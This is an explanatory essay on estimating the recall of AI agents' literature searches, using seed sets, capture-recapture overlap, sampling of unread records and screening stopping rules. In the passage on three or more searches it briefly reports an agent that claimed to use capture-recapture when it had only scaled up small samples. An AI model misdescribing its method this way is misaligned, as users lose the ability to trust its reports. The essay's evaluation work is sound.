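A model may remember the known papers rather than find them by searching. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, found that models give the details of highly cited papers more accurately, and almost word for word above roughly 1,000 citations. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that models given the same request repeatedly tend to name the same real papers, especially famous ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten references from memory on each of 24 topics. Accuracy rose with the amount of published work on the topic and, in the 16 models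 used for the main analysis, also with model size. A set of known papers that tests one model fairly may therefore be too easy for a larger one.

A remembered paper is still a good source for the report, but it can't show how well the agent finds papers it doesn't remember. If the agent remembered 8 of the 20 seeds and its searches found 6 of the other 12, the score would be 70%, even though the searches found only 50% of the seeds it didn't remember. The search record can help distinguish remembered papers from those found by searching. A query that contains a paper's exact title before any result has shown it suggests that the title came from memory.

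Second, the agent may find the seeds together in an earlier survey. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) asked AI systems to write surveys on 100 topics, each with a published survey as the reference, and checked how many outputs took a substantial part of their content from that survey. Of the 197 outputs from deep research agents, 93 did so, made up of 85 of the 99 from Gemini Deep Research and 8 of the 98 from Qwen Deep Research. The true numbers may be higher, because the check could only catch outputs that mentioned the survey's title.

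The two audits didn't find the problem in the same products. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven agents and recorded 119 cases in 504 runs where an agent retrieved the survey whose references it was supposed to find. Qwen accounted for 77 of them and Gemini for 8. The audits counted different things, since an agent can retrieve a survey without using it. Retrieving the survey didn't guarantee a good result, as most cases in *TaxoBench* came from the weakest agents. Similarly, when Guo and colleagues excluded the affected outputs, the deep research agents' average match with the published surveys fell only from 0.15 to 0.14. That score isn't specific to references, so it is weak evidence about seed sets.

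Opening an earlier survey helps the user, but it can make the agent's search look more thorough than it was. Suppose 12 of the doctor's 20 seeds come from one review, and the agent opens that review, cites all 12, and finds only 2 of the other 8. It has found 70% of the seeds overall, but the 25% it found outside the review is a better guide to how well it will find papers that the review missed or that appeared later.

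Third, someone may show the agent the seeds. A user might paste a few key papers into the request as examples, or a developer might adjust the agent's instructions until it finds the seeds. An agent that can browse the web may come across a published seed list.

### Choosing better seeds

The simplest precaution is to hide some of the seeds. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026) split its known papers at random, using five-sixths to build the search and the rest to test it. This prevents tuning on the test seeds but leaves few seeds for testing. With 20 seeds, a sixth is about three, and the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. An agent doesn't need seeds to build its search, so the doctor can hide all 20 and check the finished report for them. Testing the run that produced the report is best, because the agent may search differently next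 time.

A model can remember seeds from its training data even when they are hidden from the agent. Using seeds published after the model's training ended prevents this, at least until the next model comes out. The seeds themselves have to be new, not just the papers that cite them. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* used 250 papers newer than the training data of every model it tested, but the search had to find the papers they cite, which are necessarily older, so a model could have remembered many of those. Guo and colleagues suggest using topics that arose after training, which would also make the agent less likely to find a ready-made survey. However, databases can be slow to add new papers, so a low score on new seeds may partly reflect those delays.

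Using obscure papers as seeds reduces the effect of both the model's memory and the bias toward well-known papers. These seeds can come from little-cited papers, conference volumes and studies that an expert found by hand. The doctor can also ask the model, with its search tools switched off, to name papers on the topic, and set aside any seeds it lists. But using only obscure seeds underestimates recall. In the earlier example, the agent found 43% of the lesser-known papers and 85% of the well-known ones, while its recall for the whole literature was 60%. Reporting separate scores for lesser-known and well-known papers is more informative than looking for a single fair score.

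Finally, each subquestion needs its own seeds and its own score. Suppose the doctor's 20 seeds include five on each subquestion.

| Subquestion | Seeds found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| For which patients? | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| At what dose? | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| What are the side effects? | 0 of 5 | 0% to 43% |

The overall score is still 70%, which gives no hint that the agent found none of the seeds on side effects.

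Five seeds are too few to show whether the agent covered dose less well than effectiveness, but they give the doctor reason to go back to the search record and check whether the agent ever looked for side effects.

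## Estimating the total from the overlap of independent searches

A second search can be used in place of a seed set. If two searches for the same papers are independent, the number of papers found by both indicates how many exist, including those that neither found. This method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, then catches more and counts how many carry a mark. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to two people searching the literature.

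Suppose search A finds *n*₁ relevant papers, search B finds *n*₂, and *m* papers appear in both. A has then found a share *m*/*n*₂ of B's papers. If B's papers are typical, A has found about the same share of all *N* relevant papers, so

*n*₁ ÷ *N* ≈ *m* ÷ *n*₂, which gives *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

In the invented example, the agent found 60 of the 100 relevant papers. An independent search that also finds 60 should share about 36 of them with the agent, because 60% of 60 is 36. A user who sees only these three numbers can recover the total:

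60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100

The two searches found 60 + 60 − 36 = 84 different papers, so about 16 of the estimated 100 appeared in neither. The seed test used the same arithmetic. The search found 14 of the 20 seeds, which gave an estimated total of 60 × 20 ÷ 14 ≈ 86 papers. A second search usually supplies more papers than a seed list, and nobody needs to know of them beforehand.

### Chapman's correction and the Elicit counts

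The simple formula fails if the searches share no papers, because it then divides by zero, and it is biased when the numbers are small. A correction that Chapman published in 1951 avoids the division by zero and reduces the bias:

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness*, also give its variance:

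variance = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) ÷ [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)]

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. For the invented example, the estimate is still about 100, with an interval of 87 to 112.

Lau and Golder's counts are enough to estimate how many studies both Elicit and the original reviewers missed, though Lau and Golder didn't make that estimate themselves. The estimates below apply Chapman's formula to those counts, with the original search as A and Elicit as B. Elicit's count includes only studies that met the original review's inclusion rules.

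| Review topic | Original search | Elicit | Both | Found by either | Estimated total (95% interval) | Original search's recall: reported | Original search's recall: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 16 | 12 | 45 | 54 (45–66) | 91% | 76% |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 | 52 | 54 (52–57) | 92% | 89% |
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 16 | 14 | 58 | 64 (58–73) | 97% | 88% |
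| Physical activity programmes | 50 | 13 | 12 | 51 | 54 (51–61) | 98% | 93% |

The lower limits are simply the numbers already found, because the formula's own limits were below them.

The reported recall leaves out any study that both searches missed, which matters most for breast reconstruction. Elicit found only 16 relevant studies on that topic, and the original search had missed four of them. If it missed a quarter of the studies Elicit happened to find, it probably missed about a quarter of the others too. For fertility treatment, the original search had missed only four of Elicit's 36 studies, so the estimate of its recall barely changes.

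### Why a small overlap gives an unreliable total

Because the formula divides by the overlap, a small overlap makes the estimated total very sensitive to chance. If the two breast reconstruction searches had each found the same number of studies but shared 11 instead of 12, the estimated total would have risen by nearly five. One fewer shared study in the fertility searches would have raised their estimated total by less than two.

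Searches that find few of the relevant papers therefore give imprecise estimates of how many they missed. If two searches each find 20 of the 100 papers in the invented example, they should share about four. Chapman's formula then gives an estimated total of about 87. The interval runs from 36, the number already found, to 141, so the user would learn almost nothing about how many papers are missing.

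Webster and Kemp give a more extreme example from epidemiology, in which one list has 21 entries, the other has 19, and only one entry is on both. The simple formula gives a total of 399 and Chapman's gives 219. A second shared entry would halve the simple estimate.

They also argue that Chapman's formula tends to give too low an average, because the true total could be far above the most likely value but can't be below the number already found. For two searches that both try to find everything, they estimate the number missed by both as

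(*n*₁ − *m* + 1)(*n*₂ − *m* + 1) ÷ *m*

For breast reconstruction, this gives 12 or 13 missing studies, compared with nine from Chapman's formula, and lowers the original search's estimated recall to about 71%. For fertility treatment, the two formulas differ by less than one study. If the choice of formula noticeably changes the estimate, the overlap is probably too small to support more than a rough range.

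### When the estimate is too low

The formula assumes that a paper found by A is no more likely than any other to be found by B. In practice, the same papers tend to be easy for both searches to find, even if neither search influences the other.

Suppose again that 40 of the 100 relevant papers are well known and 60 are not. Each search finds 34 of the well-known papers and 26 of the others. Within each group the searches are independent, so they should share

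34 × 34 ÷ 40 + 26 × 26 ÷ 60 ≈ 29 + 11 = 40

papers. The estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 40 = 90. The searches have found 80 different papers, so the user would expect 10 to be missing when the true number is 20. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right totals of 40 and 60, but this works only if the user can sort the papers into such groups.

The error can be much larger in real data. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) describes a 1998 estimate of the size of the indexable web, based on the overlap of six search engines. The estimate was known to be a lower bound because the engines tended to hold the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others put the total about 2.5 times as high.

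The estimate excludes papers that neither search can reach. Suppose 30 of the 100 papers are in books that neither database holds, and each search finds 60 of the other 70. The two searches would have about 51 papers in common, and the estimated total would be 70. Each search's recall would appear to be 86%, when it is actually 60%. Webster and Kemp warn that both searchers can miss a hard-to-find group of papers and so overestimate their coverage. They still recommend making the estimate, because a lower bound on the number missing is better than no figure.

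A related mistake is to apply the estimate to more material than the searches covered. In one review that Webster and Kemp describe, two authors screened the same collection of just over 8,000 papers. One selected 177 as relevant and the other 265, with 171 in common. The overlap suggests that both overlooked about four relevant papers in the collection, but it can't be used to estimate how many the database search missed. Similarly, having two models screen the 10,000 unread records in the invented example could show how many relevant ones both overlooked, but not how many relevant papers lie outside those records.

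### When the estimate is too high

If two searches tend to find different papers, the estimated total will be too high. Suppose half of the 100 papers are in English and half in Chinese. Search A finds 45 of the English papers and 15 of the Chinese ones, and search B does the reverse. Each has found 60, but they should share only 27, so the formula gives 133.

A second search is most useful to a reader when it covers what the first neglected, but its overlap with the first then gives too high an estimate of how many papers are still missing.

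The fertility review may have had this problem to some extent. All four trials that only Elicit found were outside MEDLINE and Embase, the two main medical databases, while Semantic Scholar lacked five of the 48 studies from the original review. So each search could reach some studies that were difficult or impossible for the other to find. If the same papers were also easy for both searches to find, the two errors would partly cancel, but the counts don't show by how much.

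Errors in matching have a similar effect. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) found in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* that references in systematic reviews often differ slightly from the corresponding database records, so a program that looks only for identical titles misses many matches. In the invented example, failing to match four of the 36 shared papers would raise the estimated total from 100 to about 113. Matching two different papers by mistake would lower it. The user also has to decide whether to count papers or studies. For example, the 41 breast reconstruction publications report on only 35 studies.

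Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, show that the estimate can change when some records can't be matched between sources. They compared the cases known to Belgium's national reference centre with those reported by a separate network of laboratories. The overlap suggested that the centre received 85% of diagnosed cases, close to the 83% they calculated for 2019 from a survey of nearly all the country's laboratories. Literature searches rarely allow such a check. When they added the cases that couldn't be matched because they lacked a birth date, sex or postcode, the overlap estimate fell to 80%.

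Different relevance judgements can also distort the estimate. Suppose search B keeps ten extra papers that search A's inclusion rules would exclude. B's count rises to 70 while the overlap stays at 36, and the estimated total becomes 117. To avoid this, before counting *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m*, the user can merge the two sets of results, remove duplicates, and have one person or model judge every paper by the same rules without seeing which search found it. Both searches also need the same cutoff date, since a paper published after the first search would otherwise look like one that search had missed.

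### Why another run of the same model isn't independent

Running an agent twice and comparing the results takes almost no effort, but the runs may differ considerably. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven research agents to find the 19 primary references behind a table in an older review about calcium binding in heart muscle. Across five runs, Anthropic's agent, from the period of Claude Opus 4.8, found between 37% and 74% of the references, or about 7 to 14.

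Such variation doesn't make the runs independent. If the 14 references from the best run included all seven from the worst, the formula would give 14 × 7 ÷ 7 = 14, and the best run would appear to have found everything. More consistent runs would make the problem worse. OpenAI's agent, from the GPT-5.5 period, found about seven references in each run. If every run found the same seven, the estimated total would be seven. Romanov and colleagues report how many references each run found but not how much the runs overlapped, so these examples only illustrate the risk.

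Another of their experiments indirectly suggests that repeated runs share errors. Models judged whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue met each of 23 reporting criteria. The majority verdict from five runs of one model agreed with human reviewers 89.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% for five different models. Running the same model repeatedly produced little change. The experiment tested reading rather than searching, but an agent that repeatedly makes the same judgement about a paper will probably also repeat some of its searches and exclusions.

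Using two models with one search engine removes only part of the dependence. The models may write different queries, but both will miss a paper that is missing from the index or that the engine ranks too low. They may also produce the same famous papers from their training. Paris and colleagues describe a similar effect in web crawling, where crawls that start from the same pages keep returning to the same part of the web. Two models given the same prompt, example papers and search engine are likely to keep finding the same part of the literature, and the large overlap will make the estimated total too low.

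### Making the second search different

A second search should differ from the first in the ways most likely to have caused the first to miss papers. It should also be able to find most of the same literature, because searches of separate parts of the literature would overlap too little and make the estimated total too high.

Searching a different index can find papers that the first one doesn't contain. Rezaee used both a preprint archive and a computer science database because 40% of the review's papers existed only as preprints. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey built mainly from preprints, tested its coverage with four web searches of an archive of language-technology papers. The searches found ten relevant papers, eight of which were already in the survey's collections. The survey acknowledges that the test is small and favours papers that are easy to find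 with a search engine.

Someone who hasn't seen the first set of queries can write the second to vary the vocabulary, or the user can combine a keyword search with a search by meaning. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used a keyword search and a search by meaning on a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. The keyword search flagged 49 markets, the search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 appeared in both, so together they flagged 75. Chapman's formula gave an estimated total of 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. The paper doesn't treat 91 as the true total, because both methods probably favoured the same markets.

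Rewording an English query won't retrieve many papers in other languages, so language needs separate attention. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists among its limitations that it used a single search engine and included only peer-reviewed papers in English. A second search with the same restrictions couldn't show how many papers they excluded.

Zhong and colleagues recommend citation tracing, which can find papers whose wording wouldn't match any query. But tracing from papers found in the first search tends to lead back to that search's results, so it is better to start from an older review or an expert's list. Even then, keyword searches and citation tracing may both miss the newest papers.

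Only one of the two searches needs to be equally likely to find every paper. Paris and colleagues show that comparing any web crawl with a random sample of pages gives the crawl's coverage correctly on average, however selective the crawl was. In the invented example, if search B is equally likely to find well-known and lesser-known papers, it should share 36 of its 60 papers with the agent. The estimated total is then again 100, even though the agent strongly favours well-known papers.

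A user could come close to such an even search by choosing journal volumes at random and reading their full tables of contents. Spoor and colleagues did something similar for one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, when they compared a Medline search for randomised trials with a hand search of the issues from January 1984 to October 1994. Together, the two searches found 158 articles, including 115 that both found, and they missed an estimated two more, with an interval of zero to six. The Medline search missed articles because of poor indexing or uninformative abstracts, while the hand search missed them through human error. These causes differ enough to make independence plausible. The estimate applies only to trials in that journal.

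An agent asked to make this estimate should report *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m*, so that the user can repeat the calculation. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent told to estimate the number of valuable documents in several collections from the overlap between them. The agent named capture-recapture as its method, but had only scaled up the results of small samples, such as nine valuable documents out of 30. It had already downloaded the document fingerprints it needed to detect the overlap, but didn't use them.

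### Three or more searches

With three searches, the user can learn something from the counts about how the searches depend on each other. Each paper falls into one of eight groups according to which searches found it, and the user knows the size of every group except the papers that no search found. A log-linear model estimates that missing count by predicting the logarithm of each count from how many papers each search finds and how strongly particular searches overlap. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) explains that such models can allow for dependence between some of the searches, but must assume that there is no additional interaction involving all of them at once.

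Suppose three searches each find 60 of the 100 papers in the invented example, all with the same preference for well-known ones. On average, all three will share about 29 papers, each pair will share another 11 that the third misses, and each search will find nine that the others miss. Together, the searches will find 29 + 33 + 27 = 89 papers and miss 11.

A model that treats the searches as independent estimates that only about four are missing. One that allows every pair to be dependent estimates

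29 × 9 × 9 × 9 ÷ (11 × 11 × 11) ≈ 16

The true number lies between them. The independent model fits the seven counts well enough that a standard statistical test wouldn't reject it, so a user could easily choose it and conclude that the searches were nearly complete.

Published estimates depend on the model in the same way. *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (Rücker, Reiser and colleagues, 2011) compares two ways of choosing a model for each of two medical reviews. One is to select the best of several models by hand, and the other is boosting, which builds a model in small steps and adds optional terms only if they improve it. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* (Friedrich, Groll and colleagues, 2022) identifies the topics of the reviews.

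| Review topic | Missing articles, model chosen by hand (95% interval) | Missing articles, boosting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing blocked bile duct stents | 82 (52–128) | 127 (86–186) |
| Iron overload in sickle cell disease | 140 (116–168) | 188 (159–223) |

Rücker and colleagues prefer boosting because it was less prone to overfitting (fitting accidental patterns in the counts). But nobody knows how many articles were missing, so the comparison can't show which estimate was more accurate. Each interval also covers only the uncertainty within one model. A reader who saw only the interval of 52 to 128 for the stent review would not know that another reasonable model gave a central estimate of 127.

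One way to show this uncertainty is to average the estimates from several models. *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* did this to estimate how many bicycle crashes were missing from several New Zealand databases, giving more weight to models that fitted the counts better. Averaging won't correct an error that all the models share, such as assuming that every group of papers can be found by at least one search.

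Chao's lower bound, named after the statistician Anne Chao, avoids choosing among these models by answering a more modest question. It estimates the smallest number of missing papers that the counts support, even if some papers are harder to find than others. If *f*₁ papers appear in exactly one of *k* searches and *f*₂ in exactly two, the number missing is at least about

(*k* − 1) ÷ *k* × *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

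In the three-search example, *f*₁ is 27 and *f*₂ is 33, so the formula estimates that at least seven papers are missing. The true number is 11. The formula works best when the searches find similar numbers of papers and don't influence one another, but even then the estimate can exceed the true number by chance. Some reviewers use such estimates to decide when to stop searching.

### What reviewers have found with it

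Adding another database can change the estimate by more than its interval suggests. Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, examined a review of ways to measure the quality of care for injured adults. MEDLINE and Embase together supplied 174 articles for full-text reading, and the estimated total was 186 (interval 180 to 194). Adding a third database, CINAHL, brought the number found to 186, matching that estimate, but raised the estimated total to 236 (interval 211 to 284). CINAHL specialises in nursing and related fields, so it probably reached articles that the two general medical databases both tended to miss.

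The estimate also depends on what counts as relevant. Of the 186 articles, 40 met the rules for the final review, and for these the estimated total was only 43. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009) also reports a much larger gap before full-text screening, in an earlier review of decision aids for osteoporosis. Before screening, four databases had supplied 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 potentially relevant articles. After screening, the count was 42 of an estimated 49. The articles that survive screening may be easier to find because they describe their subject more clearly. Another possibility is that the missing articles are hard to find in every database and so don't show up in the overlap.

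An estimate based on overlap excludes unpublished trials unless one of the searches covers a trial registry. It can still reveal that a search has missed obscure published studies, which may include more null results than the well-known ones. *Capture recapture method for assessing publication bias* estimated that a search had found 87.2% of the relevant studies and missed about five, and suggested the method as an alternative to funnel plots.

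## Sampling the unread records and deciding when to stop

Estimating the total number of relevant papers from the overlap between two searches requires running a second search. If the only concern is records the agent retrieved but never read, it is simpler to read a random sample of them, which gives an estimated upper limit on how many relevant papers they contain. The most reliable rule for deciding when to stop reading uses the same calculation.

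### What a clean sample proves

In the invented example, the agent cites 60 relevant papers and leaves 10,000 records unread. Suppose a reviewer draws 300 of those records at random, reads them in two and a half hours, and finds nothing relevant. It is tempting to conclude that hardly anything is missing. But if *K* of the *N* unread records are relevant, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is about

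(1 − *n*/*N*)ᴷ

If 98 relevant records remain unread and the sample of 300 covers 3% of the unread records, the chance that it misses all 98 is about 0.97⁹⁸, or 5%. Finding no relevant records in the sample therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 98 remain and that recall, with 60 already found, exceeds 60/(60 + 98), or 38%.

The true number of missing relevant records is 40, but a sample of 300 unread records would contain none of them about 30% of the time. The most likely result is one relevant record, which gives an estimate of about 33 missing but is also consistent with as many as 155. Recall could therefore be as low as 28%.

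| Size of clean sample | Reading time | Most that could remain | Lowest recall | Chance of a clean sample if 40 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 hours | 97 | 38% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 28 | 68% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 17 hours | 13 | 82% | 0.01% |
| 5,300 | 44 hours | 3 | 95% | Practically zero |

Supporting a claim of 95% recall requires ruling out four or more missing papers, which takes a sample of about 5,300 records, over half of the unread records. A much smaller sample can refute the claim if many papers are missing. With 40 missing, a sample of 1,000 would contain about four of them.

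These limits assume that whoever judges the sample recognises every relevant record. If the judge overlooks a third of them, as Elicit's screening did in the early 2025 comparison, almost 150 papers could be missing even when the judge finds no relevant records in a sample of 300.

### Stopping rules from computer-assisted screening

Medical reviewers face the same problem when software ranks records for them. A model learns from each decision to include or exclude a record and keeps moving the most promising unread records to the front. This saves work only if the reviewers stop before the end of the list.

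*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) compared several stopping rules on 21 completed reviews. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 rules on 81 sets of screening decisions. The last column of the table gives their results, using a recall target of 95% for rules that have a target.

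| Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of irrelevant records | A chosen length, such as 50 | Nothing | Average recall of 34% |
| Rate in an initial random sample | A sample read before ranking starts | Nothing | Missed the target in 51% of runs |
| Curve fitted to the finds | The order in which relevant records appeared | A confidence level, if the curve has the assumed shape | Missed the target in 23% of runs |
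| Hypothesis test | A recall target, a confidence level and a sample | The chosen confidence that recall has reached the target | Never missed the target |
| Chao's estimator | Several separate rankings of the same records | An estimated minimum for the total | Not tested |

Stopping after a run of irrelevant records is the easiest rule to apply and one of the worst. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests, stopping after 50 in a row saved 41% of the reading on average, but recall fell short of 95% in 39% of cases. A run is evidence that relevant records are rare among those left, but a large pile can still contain many of them. In the invented example, a random sample of 50 unread records would contain no relevant ones 82% of the time, even though 40 relevant records remain.

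Ranked lists also have long stretches with no relevant records. Repke and colleagues suspect that the model keeps selecting one kind of paper, and that relevant records start appearing again when it reaches another cluster. An agent that keeps rewording the same query could plausibly go through a similar stretch.

Plateaus also cause errors in stopping rules based on curves. These rules plot the number of relevant papers found against the number of records read. Some extrapolate the curve to estimate the total number of relevant papers, while others look for the "knee" where the curve flattens. Extrapolation achieved an average recall of 84%, but recall was 23% or lower in a tenth of runs. The knee method averaged 90%, but recall was 36% or lower in the worst tenth of runs.

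Estimating the number of relevant records from an initial random sample avoids plateaus, but the estimate is too rough. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen give the example of a collection of 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and a sample of 1,000. In 48% of cases, the estimate leads reviewers to stop before they reach 95% recall. In another 29%, it is so high that reviewers read every record without reaching the target calculated from it. Reviewers save work and reach 95% recall in only 23% of cases.

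The hypothesis test makes the uncertainty explicit. It starts by assuming that recall is below the target and asks how likely the sample would be in that case. If reviewers found *r* relevant records before sampling and *k* more in the sample, the smallest number of relevant records in the unread pile that would put recall below a target *t* is

⌊(*r* + *k*)/*t* − *r* + 1⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 60 papers found, none in the sample and a target of 95%, this gives 4, the number that the sample of 5,300 had to rule out. Reviewers stop if a pile with that many relevant records would yield *k* or fewer in the sample less than 5% of the time.

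In the 2020 tests, this rule missed its target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading. A variant that treats the latest stretch of ranked records as a random sample missed it in 1% of runs and saved 17%. The variant is safe as long as records further down the ranking are no more likely to be relevant than those just read. Neither version formally accounts for repeated testing during screening, though the results suggest this matters little in practice.

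Müller-Hansen helped devise this test and also co-wrote the 2026 evaluation in which it came out best, but the evaluation's code is public. The test's main drawback is the extra reading. At a 95% target, reviewers read 34% of the records they could have skipped with perfect knowledge. The extra reading is greatest when relevant papers are rare. In one collection, reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant records and had 5,029 records left, and the test had to rule out the possibility that three or more of those were relevant. Repke and colleagues mostly excluded collections in which fewer than 1% of records were relevant, and the invented example is right at that limit.

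Chao's lower bound uses the number of papers found once and the number found twice to estimate how many are missing. It can also serve as a stopping rule. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) obtain the overlap without a second reviewer by running four different classifiers and a random selection side by side. In one run on 2,481 records, 120 of them relevant, the five together had found 92 relevant records after 500 decisions. The estimated total was 116, with an interval of 103 to 145. A cautious reviewer would calculate recall from the upper limit, 92 out of 145 or 63%, and continue screening.

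The estimate can be too low, because all four classifiers rely on the words in the abstract and may all have trouble with an oddly worded paper. The method also requires more reading. Even with perfect stopping, the combined ranking required reading 33% of the records to reach 95% recall, compared with 22% for a standard ranking.

All these rules apply only to the records that the search returned. In the early 2025 comparison, Elicit's 500 records per review contained 53% of the studies in the original reviews. Even if a stopping rule correctly certified 95% recall within those records, recall for the literature would be about 50%.

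*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read, and 57 of them did not state the rule for deciding when to stop reading. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) argues that reviewers should be able to state the recall they aimed for and how confident they are that they reached it.

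### Stopping when the decision is settled

A doctor may have enough evidence to decide whether to prescribe a treatment before a review finds 95% of the relevant studies. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose stopping once further studies seem unlikely to change the decision. They tested this approach on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests, such as whether a test detects more than 75% of cases. Their better rule recalculates the pooled estimate after each relevant study and stops when its 95% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

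For detecting cases, this rule stopped the reading after about a quarter of the records, with 42% of the relevant ones found. The resulting decision matched the one based on the full evidence 92.6% of the time. For false alarms, where the threshold was 10%, the rule found 31% of the relevant records and the decisions matched 97% of the time. These are good results for such low recall, but a version of the knee rule saved just as much reading for detecting cases, and its decisions matched 98% of the time.

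The rule's result also depends on which studies the agent reads first. In the earlier five-study example, suppose the doctor would prescribe the treatment only if its effect exceeds 0.10. The study that found 0.40 has an interval of about 0.20 to 0.60, so an agent that read it first would stop. An agent that had read only the three positive studies would also stop, because their combined interval is 0.24 to 0.46. With all five studies, the interval is 0.02 to 0.38, which includes 0.10, so the decision is still open. Checking the interval after every study also makes it more likely that the search will end too soon by chance.

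In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), Fletcher and Stevenson add the cost of reading. The reviewer continues only if

chance that the next record is informative × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

Suppose a wrong decision costs £10,000, whether the doctor uses a treatment that doesn't work or rejects one that does, and the doctor is 90% sure that this treatment works. Knowing the truth would save 0.10 × £10,000 = £1,000 on average. If 40 of the 10,000 unread records are relevant, the next one is worth at most 0.004 × £1,000 = £4. Reading it takes half a minute, perhaps 50p of someone's time, so the doctor should continue. At 99.9% certainty, the same record is worth at most 4p, so the doctor should stop even though 40 relevant records remain unread.

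Fletcher and Stevenson tried this on patent searches, where a single earlier invention can defeat an application. One version stopped after 3.4 documents on average, with 8% of the relevant ones found, and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A rule based on recall required reading 2,148 documents and always led to the right decision. For reviews of medical tests, in the setting that demanded the strongest evidence before adopting a test, the best version stopped after 465 records, and its decisions matched those based on the full evidence 94% of the time. Reading about 6,000 records raised this to 100%.

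Whether those six points are worth reading 5,500 more records depends on how serious a mistake is, and in these experiments the researchers set the penalties. The rule also needs good estimates of how likely each record is to be informative, which an agent entering a new field may not have. In one of the three medical settings, stopping after a fixed 100 records scored best.

### How missing studies change the results

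The argument for stopping early is that pooled results barely change when studies are missing. Marshall and colleagues tested this by recalculating the main result of 2,512 Cochrane reviews without the studies that a quicker search would miss. They measured the change in the pooled odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with and without treatment.

| Shortcut | Studies kept | Result changed by less than 5% | Result changed by 20% or more | No usable data left |
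|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed only | 89% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| Last 20 years only | 77% | 71% | 10% | 11% |
| Trials with at least 100 people | 52% | 46% | 15% | 25% |
| Largest trial only | 16% | 34% | 43% | 2% |

Losing one study in nine barely changed most results, but in about one review in ten, the result either changed by at least 20% or lost all its data. Statistical significance changed in 6.5% of the reviews. The PubMed figures are too optimistic for agents, because Marshall and colleagues counted every study in PubMed as found, and agents miss many papers in the databases they search.

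These findings are compatible with Fletcher and Stevenson's. An odds ratio can change by 20% and still support the same decision if it was far from the threshold. The reviews also differ in size, since Fletcher and Stevenson kept only questions with at least five usable studies, while the median Cochrane result came from four. A single missing study could therefore change a Cochrane result substantially.

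The shortcuts did not appear to shift results systematically for or against treatments. They excluded studies by database, date or size, regardless of their findings. If an agent reads supportive papers first, the studies it leaves out depend partly on their conclusions, so its errors are less likely to cancel out.

The acceptable risk depends on the user. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey of 556 guideline developers and policy makers in which the median respondent would accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from a quick review. Fletcher and Stevenson's rule for test accuracy would just meet that standard with its 7.4% error rate, but that rate counts only wrong decisions, not wrong estimates.

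### When a missing study matters

A missing study matters most when the report has few others. If three equally precise trials average an effect of 0.35, adding a fourth that found −0.05 lowers the mean to 0.25. With 20 such trials, the same addition lowers it only to 0.33.

The random sample can show whether the missing studies could overturn a decision. Suppose 20 of the agent's 60 papers are equally precise trials of effectiveness with a mean of 0.35, and the doctor needs an effect above 0.10. If *m* missing trials found no effect at all, the mean would be

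20 × 0.35 ÷ (20 + *m*)

which stays above 0.10 as long as *m* is below 50. A clean sample of 300 allows up to 97 missing papers, so it doesn't settle the question. A clean sample of 1,000 allows 28, and even if all of them were null trials, the mean would be about 0.15. The doctor could then act on the estimate although recall might be as low as 68%. This protects only against missing trials in the unread pile that found nothing. Trials that found harm would lower the mean further.

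Reviews of side effects need a higher standard for deciding when to stop. One large trial may be the only one able to detect a rare and serious reaction, and 20 small trials that agree about effectiveness can't replace it. The same applies when only one study covers a subgroup, such as children.

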